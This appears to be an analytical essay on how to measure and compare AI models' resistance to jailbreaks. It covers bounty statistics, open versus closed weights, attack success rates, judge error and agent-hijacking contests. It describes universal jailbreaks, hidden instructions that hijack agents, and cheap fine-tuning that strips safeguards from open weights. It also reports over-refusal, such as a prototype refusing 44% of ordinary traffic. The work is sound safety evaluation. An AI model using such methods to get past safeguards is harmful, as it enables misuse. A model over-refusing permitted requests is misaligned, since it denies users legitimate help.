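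One other report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a mistake in how they had set up the service, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The team reasonably left this out of a test of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the service. Counting it as one find in 3,000 hours raises the 95% upper limit to about one per 630 hours.

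The prototype was also too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A clean record for such a system provides little evidence about the more permissive version customers would get.

The February 2025 public contest described earlier tested a model protected by the same kind of classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and they found one clearly universal jailbreak.

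One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is within the limit from the bounty, which would have allowed three or four. But it shows that such classifiers can have universal jailbreaks even though the bounty found none. The comparison is rough because the contest covered only chemical weapons and made attacks easier in some ways. Participants got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update its classifiers during the contest.

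The timing of the successes is a bigger problem for the 3/n rule. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four participants did in the last two. If people put in the same number of hours each day, stopping after five days would have left about 2,600 hours without a success, and the rule would have given an upper limit of one success per 880 hours. In the remaining 1,100 hours or so, the rate was one per 260 hours, more than three times that limit.

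Four successes are too few to prove much, and the cash prizes announced on the third day may have attracted more effort later. But we would expect this pattern if people learn as they go, whereas the 3/n rule assumes that the hundredth hour of work is no more productive than the first.

Counting people instead of hours avoids part of this problem. If none of 183 people succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3/183, or 1.6%, so as many as one in 60 similar people might have succeeded with the same time and incentives. In the public contest, about one participant in 85 passed every level.

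### Claims about Claude Fable 5

Developers made similar claims in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. On 30 June, it wrote that nobody had found one since, but also that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Its claims about universal jailbreaks don't cover narrower techniques such as Amazon's.

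"Thousands" of hours is too vague for a useful calculation. The limit is one flaw per 670 hours if it means 2,000 hours, and one per 3,000 if it means 9,000. The total also combines hours from specialists and less experienced testers, who could find flaws at rates that differ many times over.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Fable 5, so at most about 0.3% of such attacks would be universal. But this limit is almost no guide to how often attacks designed by experts would be universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of those that experts designed.

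Such limits therefore apply only to searchers like those who took part, with similar tools, access and rewards. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were only a subset of possible attackers, and add that the bounty paid out once an answer reached half the normal level of detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger. Criminals, foreign intelligence services and people who refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement are probably missing from every such test.

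Combining clean records from several tests doesn't solve this if the testers are the same. The UK institute attacked prototypes of the 2025 classifiers and Fable 5. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) also thank the institute, FAR.AI and a US government centre for attacking versions of a system Anthropic developed in between. These testers are among the most skilled available, but any flaws they tend to overlook could be missing from all the results.

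### Who holds the data

The public record rarely contains what these methods need.

| Method | Data needed | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between teams | Separate lists from teams that tested the same version, detailed enough to match | The developer, if several teams report to it |
| Good–Turing and Chao | How many people found each flaw, including duplicate reports | Developers and bounty platforms |
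| Limit from a clean record | Hours or attempts, number and skill of testers, and the definition of success | Whoever ran the test |

Public lists are especially unsuitable for the Good–Turing estimate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that people report most defects only once, no matter how many users encounter them. Nearly every entry therefore looks like a flaw found once, and the estimated chance that the next find is new is close to 100% for any product. They recommend using data that software collects automatically, such as crash reports, which record how many users each defect affects. An AI developer could collect similar data by checking a sample of conversations and grouping the failures by type.

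Jailbreaks need a different source of data, because attackers don't behave like ordinary users. Bounties that pay only the first finder may still receive duplicate reports, and their operators could publish how many people reported each flaw without describing the flaws. But these bounties discourage duplicates, so the counts would make flaws look rarer than they are and the number still unreported look larger than it is.

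## How open-weight and closed models differ in exposure to testing

Counts are especially unreliable for comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because almost everything that affects a count differs between them. People can test an open-weight model however they like and for as long as they like, while the owner of a closed model can block testers or change the model at any time.

### What raises and lowers each count

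| Difference | Likely effect on the reported count |
|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Raises it for open models, because testers can use stronger methods |
| Cost per attempt | Raises it for small open models, which are cheap to run, but may lower it for the largest |
| Account bans | Lower it for closed models |
| Number of users | Raises it for the most popular models, which are mostly closed |
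| Research attention | Raises it for open models that are easy to study and for closed models that are famous |
| Reporting channels | Lower it for closed models whose bounties require secrecy |
| Outside filters | Lower it for closed models |
| Modified copies | Raise it for open models if record-keepers blame the original for a copy's failures |
| Silent updates | Lower it for closed models when nobody can reproduce a report, but may add new flaws |

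The access factor, λ, is the ratio of what an hour of search achieves with the weights to what it achieves without them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reports that attacks using the weights can outperform the best attacks that don't, so λ is probably above 1. Nobody seems to have measured it in hours of search for AI models. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for access to the source code of mature software.

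Attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed ones too. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open weights, mentions a jailbreak method discovered on Meta's open model Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Because people find such methods on the open model, its count of reported jailbreaks may be the only one that rises.

The best evidence on how researchers use the two kinds of model comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned open models and found 258 that needed access to the weights. Two thirds of these involved fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples), and 27% involved examining a model's internal workings. In 129 of the 137 papers it found that used closed models, researchers only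 sent the models prompts. In the other eight, found in a separate search, researchers fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service.

CSET deliberately reviewed fewer papers on closed models and left out papers that merely prompted open ones, so these totals don't show that open models get twice as much attention. They do show that researchers can do much more with a model when they have its weights. Researchers can still modify some closed models, though. One team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of examples.

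Reports about closed models are also harder to check. Miller and colleagues describe a team that tested ChatGPT's mathematical ability but couldn't find out which version it was using. When a developer retires a version, nobody can repeat the tests on it. If a reported jailbreak later fails, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer fixed it or the report was wrong. The weights of an open model stay the same, so anyone can check an old report.

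Developers of closed models can also stop testers before they find a jailbreak. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A banned tester may open another account, but has lost time and may give up.

A failure reported for an open-weight model may come from a copy that someone other than the developer has altered. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

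### Anderson's equivalence argument

People have argued for decades about whether publishing a program's source code makes it safer. Supporters say more readers find more bugs, and opponents reply that attackers can read the code too. In 2002, Anderson proved that publishing the code makes no difference under ideal conditions.

The proof starts from the result that after t hours of testing and repair, people find new flaws at a rate of about K/t. Suppose the testers don't have the source code, and an hour of their work achieves only 1/λ as much as it would with the code. Their t hours then achieve as much as t/λ hours with the code, so they leave more flaws in the program. An attacker who had the code would find those flaws at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But an attacker without the code works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

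They cancel only if testers and attackers have the same access:

| Testers' access | Attackers' access | Rate at which attackers find flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | K/t |
| Limited | Limited | K/t |
| Full | Limited | K/(λt) |
| Limited | Full | λK/t |

The reported count still depends on λ even when the λs cancel for attackers. Suppose two equally flawed systems, one open and one closed, have K = 5 and λ = 4. The developers of each test it for 100 hours with full access before release, and outsiders then test it for 10,000 hours. On the logarithmic curve, the outsiders find 5 × ln(101), or 23 flaws, in the open system. Their hours on the closed system are equivalent to only 2,500 with full access, so they find 5 × ln(26), or 16. If the developers fix all of these flaws, an attacker then needs about 2,000 hours to find a new one in either system, even though the open system has over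 40% more reported flaws.

Anderson lists the assumptions behind the result: there are enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent and follow the same distribution, people find them at random, and developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Much of the paper is about what happens when these assumptions fail.

Timing can favour attackers. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can quickly check whether open code is vulnerable to it, while checking a closed program may take much more work. Vendors can also be slow to repair flaws. After Anderson and colleagues warned one company about a flaw, it spent its whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

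Testers may also differ in skill and motivation. Users of open software may report problems more readily, and hostile testers usually find more than testers paid by the vendor. For example, when Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed Star Trek in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Programmers may also write better code if they expect strangers to read it, which would give open systems a lower K from the start.

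Attackers can concentrate their efforts too. A hostile government might pay people to check the dull parts of a program that volunteers rarely want to check, such as the code that runs a smartcard reader. Anderson answers that if flaws are scattered at random, no part is a better place for attackers to look than any other. That answer is weak for AI models because their testers concentrate on a few kinds of harm and a few major languages.

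### A race between attackers and defenders

Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, published in 2010, object that Anderson treats attackers and defenders as passive observers of a program that fails at random. They model the search as a race. Every day, each attacker and each defender has a small chance of finding a particular flaw, and whichever group finds it first wins. If both find it on the same day, the attackers win, because a rough attack is quicker to release than a tested repair. The chance that the defenders win is

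q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p)

where p is the chance that at least one attacker finds the flaw on a given day, and q is the same chance for the defenders. Even if the defenders were certain to find the flaw on the first day (q = 1), they would win with a probability of only 1 − p.

Their example is a program with a million lines of code, 15 vulnerabilities and 500 attackers. Each defender has a 0.001% chance per day of finding a given vulnerability. The table shows how many defenders it takes to find all 15 before the attackers find any.

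| How many times easier the code makes the search | Defenders for a 60% chance | Defenders for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10, and attackers lack the code | 1,455 | 7,360 |
| 5, and attackers lack the code | 2,931 | 15,309 |
| 2, and attackers lack the code | 7,501 | 43,869 |
| Attackers have the code too | 15,630 | 124,176 |

Härtig and colleagues conclude that secrecy can be an effective deterrent and that having more defenders doesn't generally make up for losing it.

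This contradicts Anderson less than it seems to. In Härtig and colleagues' model, defenders always have the source code, so keeping it secret hampers only the attackers. Anderson's formula also favours the closed system in that case, by a factor of λ. The two disagree about who tests closed systems. Härtig and colleagues assume that outsiders either attack a closed program or do nothing, so insiders do all the useful testing. Anderson expected outside testers without the code to do most of it, since tens of thousands of them would soon outweigh a few dozen insiders even if λ were 100. Closed AI models fall in between, because developers' staff and invited evaluators do much of the testing, but so do bounty hunters and hobbyists.

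The race model uses a guess of 500 attackers and leaves out how long repairs take to reach users. Its limit on the defenders' chances also depends on dividing time into days. With open code and the highest find rate in the paper, defenders can have at most a 69% chance of finding all 15 flaws first. If time were divided into hours, with the same people searching at the same speed, the limit would be about 98%.

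### Counts for open and closed software

Neither model shows whether open software is safer in practice. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared published vulnerabilities in eight open and nine closed programs, using records up to January 2009. Here are three of the pairs:

| Program | Source code | Published vulnerabilities | Still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | Open | 167 | 34 |
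| Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 74 | 49 |
| Thunderbird 1 | Open | 110 | 6 |
| Outlook Express 6 | Closed | 23 | 15 |
| OpenOffice 2 | Open | 19 | 4 |
| Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 99 | 4 |

Firefox had more than twice as many published vulnerabilities as Internet Explorer, but fewer that remained open to attack. The office programs show that open-source software doesn't always have more published vulnerabilities.

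Across the 17 programs, the typical severity score was 5.7 for open software and 6.8 for closed, on a scale of 0 to 10. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but a sample this small could easily miss a real one. The median share of vulnerabilities left unpatched was 17.6% for open programs and 30.4% for closed ones. The unpatched share varied so much between vendors, and even between Microsoft's own products, that Schryen concluded a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open.

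### Weights that nobody can recall

The finding that repair policy matters so much is bad news for open-weight AI models, because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Open-source software has the same problem when users ignore updates, but most of those users want a safer program, while someone who wants to misuse an AI model has good reason to keep the flawed version.

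Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same for copies people had already downloaded of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. Tse and colleagues make the same point about later fixes, which work only if the people running the copies install them. One of the two organisations behind their framework is Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, so it is acknowledging a drawback of its own products.

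This violates Anderson's assumption that developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it. In the example above, an attacker needed about 2,000 hours to find a new flaw in the open system after the developers had repaired the 23 that outsiders found. If the system were a set of downloaded weights, all 23 flaws would remain in it. An attacker who didn't know about them would still need only 20 hours on average to find a flaw, as on the day of release, and one who had read the public list wouldn't need to search. Testing after release can make the next model safer, but copies already in circulation benefit only from testing done before release.

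Someone who has the weights may not need a jailbreak. They can easily switch off filters outside the model, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside it. According to Casper and colleagues, methods designed to resist such fine-tuning have withstood only a few hundred training steps when independent testers attacked them. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost is higher for a very large model, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, puts it at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

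Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more durable protection, because it leaves little for an attacker to unlock. Casper and colleagues find this promising for whole fields of science, but less so for simple behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. However, a model that has never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a textbook.

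These problems have become more serious as open models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Jailbreak counts still matter for some uses of open models. If a bank runs an open-weight model as a customer service chatbot, its customers can't alter the bank's copy and would need a jailbreak to misuse it. But they can download the same weights and look for one on their own computers, where the bank won't see their attempts.

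### When to adjust for access

An evaluator comparing counts should decide whether to correct them for λ based on the access attackers will have. If testers had fuller access than attackers will, the count overstates what attackers can find, and the evaluator should correct it. If attackers will have the same access as the testers, correcting the count would hide risk.

Suppose models H and J are both closed. H's developer gives an outside team access to the weights, and the team finds 20 flaws in 500 hours. Another team tests J for 500 hours using only the public service and finds 12. Attackers can use only the public service for either model. If λ is 4, the first team's work was equivalent to 2,000 hours of ordinary testing. With a t₀ of 40 ordinary hours for both models, K is 20/ln(51), or 5.1, for H and 12/ln(13.5), or 4.6, for J. In 500 hours of ordinary testing, people would have found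 about 13 flaws in H, compared with the 12 found in J, so the two models are about equally flawed.

The adjusted figure depends on λ, which is uncertain. It would be 16 if λ were 2 and 11 if λ were 10, so H could be somewhat worse than J or slightly better. The evaluator should also leave out any flaw that only someone with the weights could exploit.

Now suppose the developer publishes H's weights. Attackers can then do everything the first team did, so a similar group would also find 20 flaws in 500 hours. The correct count is therefore 20, because the adjusted count of 13 would apply only to attackers who choose not to use the weights. The developer also can no longer repair these flaws in the copies that people download.

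OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by fine-tuning it for misuse. Attackers can do the same with the published weights, so adjusting the result downward would be wrong. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Attackers can also have more access than the testers did, in which case the count is too low. The US standards agency NIST (2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. But it tested only prompt-based jailbreaks, and warned that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. The result is useful to a company that wants to offer the model to customers, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk from someone who has downloaded the weights.

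A count is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states what access they had to the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting access separately from a model's measured behaviour and acknowledging in any comparison that outsiders can see less of closed models.

### Do open models look worse or better than they are?

The best argument that open models look worse than they are is that their flaws are more likely to be found and made public at almost every stage. Researchers can use their strongest methods on the weights, nobody can ban them from using the model, and they don't need to sign a confidentiality agreement. Their findings stay reproducible for years. Many researchers also choose an open model because it is easier to study, then publish a flaw that closed models share. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak before the public hears of it. By this argument,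 a long list of flaws in an open model is partly a sign of good scrutiny, which Tse and colleagues count among the main benefits of openness.

Exposure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gave open and closed models the same tests, and gpt-oss-120b did substantially worse than all the closed models.

The best argument that open models look safer than they are is that counts of reported failures miss most of the worst misuse. People who have removed a model's safeguards have no jailbreak to report, and the developer has no logs of what they do on their own computers. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A list of jailbreaks for the original models would include none of these cases. An incident database might include a few,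 but probably without naming the model.

Some open models may also have short lists of reported jailbreaks because they rarely refuse requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

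For flaws that affect ordinary users, the more convincing argument is that openness makes them easier to find and publish without making them more common. The argument that openness makes a model more dangerous is much stronger for deliberate misuse by people who can run the weights, because they can remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or motive to do this. The largest models also need expensive hardware. But one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else.

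## Tests that fix the effort in advance

Instead of correcting for unequal scrutiny, testers can give every model the same test. If the same people make the same number of attempts on each model and record every result, a model's fame and its developer's bounty rules don't affect the score. In the formula for reported counts, the testers set the search effort t, and the reporting share r is 1. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses this kind of test, with 1,000 random attacks on each of four models.

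Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals they achieve under stated rules. Two of these rates may measure quite different things, even though their shared 0 to 100% scale makes them look easy to compare.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates to survival rates in medical trials. If 65% of patients in a trial survive for three years on a new drug and 40% on the standard one, doctors use these figures to estimate the chance of survival in the larger population of patients. A success rate on 100 forbidden requests is likewise an estimate of how often attackers would get what they want from the model.

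To define that probability, testers have to state what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and what attackers can do, including how many tries they get. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which rules out, for example, comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Each test must also measure its probability accurately. Adding requests reduces random error but doesn't help a comparison meet either condition.

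In one paper they re-examined, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older method. But the researchers collected 392 answers per request with the new method and judged the most promising one, while the older method got a single final answer. The table shows how much difference extra tries can make, assuming each try has the same independent chance of success.

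| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 15 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 54% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try is almost certain to succeed at least once in 392 tries, so we can't tell from the 89% and the 31% which method is better.

The team also tested how often an attacker could succeed through repetition alone. They put 160 forbidden requests to Llama 2 7B in plain words, 50 times each, with settings that made its answers vary more. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method scored 88% on the same model and most scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but it suggests that much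 of the apparent success of these methods came from repeated attempts.

### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

Another problem is that many of the 160 requests were harmless, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they read them. The requests came from the earlier comparison, in which models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. A model that answers a harmless request gets a worse score without being any less safe. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

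Someone also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success, and testers usually give this job to another AI model. The judge can make two kinds of mistake, which affect the reported rate as follows:

reported rate = (share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it mistakes for successes × (1 − true rate))

Here is an example from the paper, with the judge's error rates worked out from the other figures:

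| | Model L | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures it mistakes for successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The models are equally easy to attack and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet model M looks considerably worse because the judge errs in a different direction on its answers. In practice, judges often mistook one of the safe ways Anthropic's Claude 2.1 responded for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models. Some AI judges also favour answers from their own model.

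A tester can correct for this by having people check a sample of each model's answers and estimating the judge's error rates from that sample. Rearranging the formula then gives the true rate, which for model M is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%.

Judge error matters most for models that resist most attacks. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of those but mistakes 3% of failed attacks for successes. The reported success rate is then 3.9%, and about three quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. Because so few successes are reported, people can check every one by hand.

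Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. They don't ask this of testers who only want to show that a flaw exists, since one genuine jailbreak proves it.

### Replaying a fixed catalogue

The easiest way to give models the same test is to run a list of known jailbreaks against each of them. 0DIN does this with its whole catalogue whenever a major model comes out. Hall reported that 130 of its jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

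The last figure, 11, is less certain than the others. Hall wrote that 0DIN ran its test before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, but also that the suspension cut testing short and made 11 a minimum. If the replay was complete, the count mainly leaves out new techniques. But a jailbreak that works once in twenty tries can easily fail in a quick replay, so more time might also have added known jailbreaks. Hall didn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts can't be converted into success rates.

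The steep fall is more believable because 0DIN sells protection and would gain more from a rise. A bigger problem is the use of old attacks, which developers have had the best chance to block. A developer can block everything in a catalogue without making new attacks much harder to find.

Catalogues can also be unfair to older models. Suppose an older model, P, and a newer one, Q, are equally robust, and a random attack has a 10% chance of working on either. A researcher tries 1,000 attacks on P and saves the 100 that work. When the researcher tests both models on this catalogue, all 100 attacks will work on P. If attacks that beat P are no more likely than others to beat Q, only about 10 will work on Q, so Q will look ten times as robust. Real jailbreaks often carry over from one model to another, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

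The fixed test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) probably has this bias. Its prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to get past GPT models. The table shows how often each model refused to help:

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
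| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI warned that it expected low scores from the older models because it had designed the prompts to beat them. It also took half the prompts from an attacker model that wasn't used to produce training data, so Astra can't have done well just by learning one attacker's style. Astra's high scores are therefore good evidence of progress against this kind of attack, but the gap between its scores and the older models' isn't a fair measure of how much weaker they were.

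### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Testers can also fix the goal and measure the effort. The UK AI Security Institute records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the experts have found one for every system they have tested. Davies said the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models from different companies.

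The institute's testers broke the weaker model in ten minutes using a public attack, but that time excludes the work other people had done to invent it. They took seven hours to break the stronger model, for which they had to develop a new attack. The times reflect the work an expert had to do at that point, but the fortyfold difference exaggerates how much longer the stronger model would hold out if testers had to find an attack on each model from scratch.

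In 2026, the institute reported that it took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final one worked.

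The seven-hour figure from 2025 was for biology, usually the best-defended domain, while the six-hour figure from 2026 was for hacking. The testers had also improved. Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. The two figures therefore don't show that safeguards had stopped improving, and Davies called time to break a "pretty rough metric".

Chance adds further uncertainty if each figure comes from a single search. If jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, as in the discovery formulas above, search times for two equally strong models would differ at least tenfold in about 18% of comparisons and at least fortyfold in about 5%. Real searches probably vary less because some of the work takes a predictable amount of time. Even so, a tenfold gap between two companies' models is weak evidence that one is stronger unless several teams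 have repeated the search.

Counting expert hours also leaves out the work that machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an attack in which the institute's team used its own algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts. An expert achieves far more in an hour with such a tool than by typing prompts by hand.

Computing time isn't a reliable measure of how much testing a model got either. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. For Astra, it reported 200,000 GPU-hours, but that doesn't mean that Astra got less testing. The Astra figure covers only one part of the automated testing, leaves out the attacker models' own computing, and came after OpenAI had made those attackers more efficient.

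### Competitions that record attempts

A public competition attracts a wider range of attackers than one laboratory could employ, and its organisers can record failed attempts as well as successes. Gray Swan runs such contests, some with the UK institute. Many involve what NIST calls agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file to make an AI agent that reads it do something harmful.

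UK AISI says one exercise with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. Like any raw count, this figure doesn't show how often attempts succeeded. If the figure counts successful attempts, the success rate would be 31% in 200,000 attempts but 3.1% in 2 million. The organisers can calculate the rate for each model from a log of attempts.

The records can also be used to compare models after different numbers of attempts. For OpenAI, Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected hijacking attacks from its contests against two models and estimated the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios on GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks dated from April 2026 or earlier, before either model came out, so this comparison is probably fairer to Sol, the older model, than OpenAI's own jailbreak test. But OpenAI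 had more time to learn from the attacks before releasing Astra than before releasing Sol.

A competitor couldn't compare its single-try rate with Astra's 8.5%, which is a rate within 15 tries. Suppose attackers succeeded on the competitor's model in 3% of single tries at the same scenarios. If attacks always worked in 3% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the rate within 15 tries would still be 3%, which is better than Astra's. If every try had the same 3% chance in every scenario, that rate would be 37%, which is much worse.

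UK AISI used attacks from one of the contests to check whether more capable models are harder to attack. Scores on a difficult science exam accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so measuring a model's general ability can't replace testing its robustness. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to companies' investment in them.

Even when a contest records attempts, the attempts on different models may not be equally skilled. If the best contestants concentrate on the hardest model because breaking it earns the most prestige, that model will look less safe relative to the others than it really is. Organisers can avoid this by assigning targets at random, or by comparing two models using only the results of people who attacked both.

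### Open and closed models in the same test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has compared Chinese open-weight models with American ones several times. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models. With public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models far easier to hijack than the American ones.

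TechRepublic wrote that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. That is very unlikely to be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. If CAISI tested those two through their developers' services, filters outside the models may explain part of the gap. But the filters can't explain all of it if gpt-oss, an open-weight American model in the same comparison, also scored between 5 and 12%.

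CAISI reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it tested the safeguards of closed American models with the filters that ordinary customers face, and ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters. Under the rule on access given above, this is a fair comparison of what attackers would encounter. It doesn't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably, because the American scores combine the model with its filters. CAISI also warned that Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

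The testers gave each model 30 requests with an openly malicious hacking purpose, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. This is fairer than using one jailbreak for every model, which would penalise a model on which that jailbreak happened to work unusually well. For agent hijacking, the testers chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that an attack that got lucky on the first set wouldn't inflate the result.

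GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits but didn't openly state a malicious purpose, it refused none. A single "hacking" score would therefore depend on how many requests of each kind the testers included.

The jailbreaks also often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. If a test recorded only whether the model complied, a vague, useless answer could count as a success. CAISI scored compliance and detail separately, although in biology it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

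Comparing a model tested without filters with one tested with them can be misleading, as OpenAI's figures for Astra show. The 97.3% refusal rate above is for the model alone. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, Astra refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The safeguards surely didn't make Astra weaker. The two tests used different requests and may have drawn the line between acceptable and harmful questions in different places. SecureBio's test is still useful for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66.2% of the same requests. However, Astra also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

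### What a fixed test misses

A fixed list of attacks can't show how a model would fare against someone who changes tactics after each failure. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. That part of the test was much narrower, covering only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, but it revealed a weakness that the fixed list missed.

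OpenAI's tests of Astra had a similar result. When its staff replayed old hacking jailbreaks and systematically varied them, none produced a working exploit that met the test's criteria. Searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

Testers can fix the effort without fixing the attacks by giving an adaptive attacker a set number of attempts. OpenAI did this with attackers that read Astra's answers and adjusted their approach over several turns. Astra passed at n attempts only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI plotted the results against the number of attempts allowed, so readers can tell whether a score refers to one attempt or 392.

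Even an adaptive test measures resistance only to attackers like those who took part. UK AISI's experts developed one attack in seven hours, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. Results also depend on what information the testers have. Four outside companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, although they could see which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own testers, who did find jailbreaks, often had more information, including the model's reasoning and the private policies behind its safeguards.

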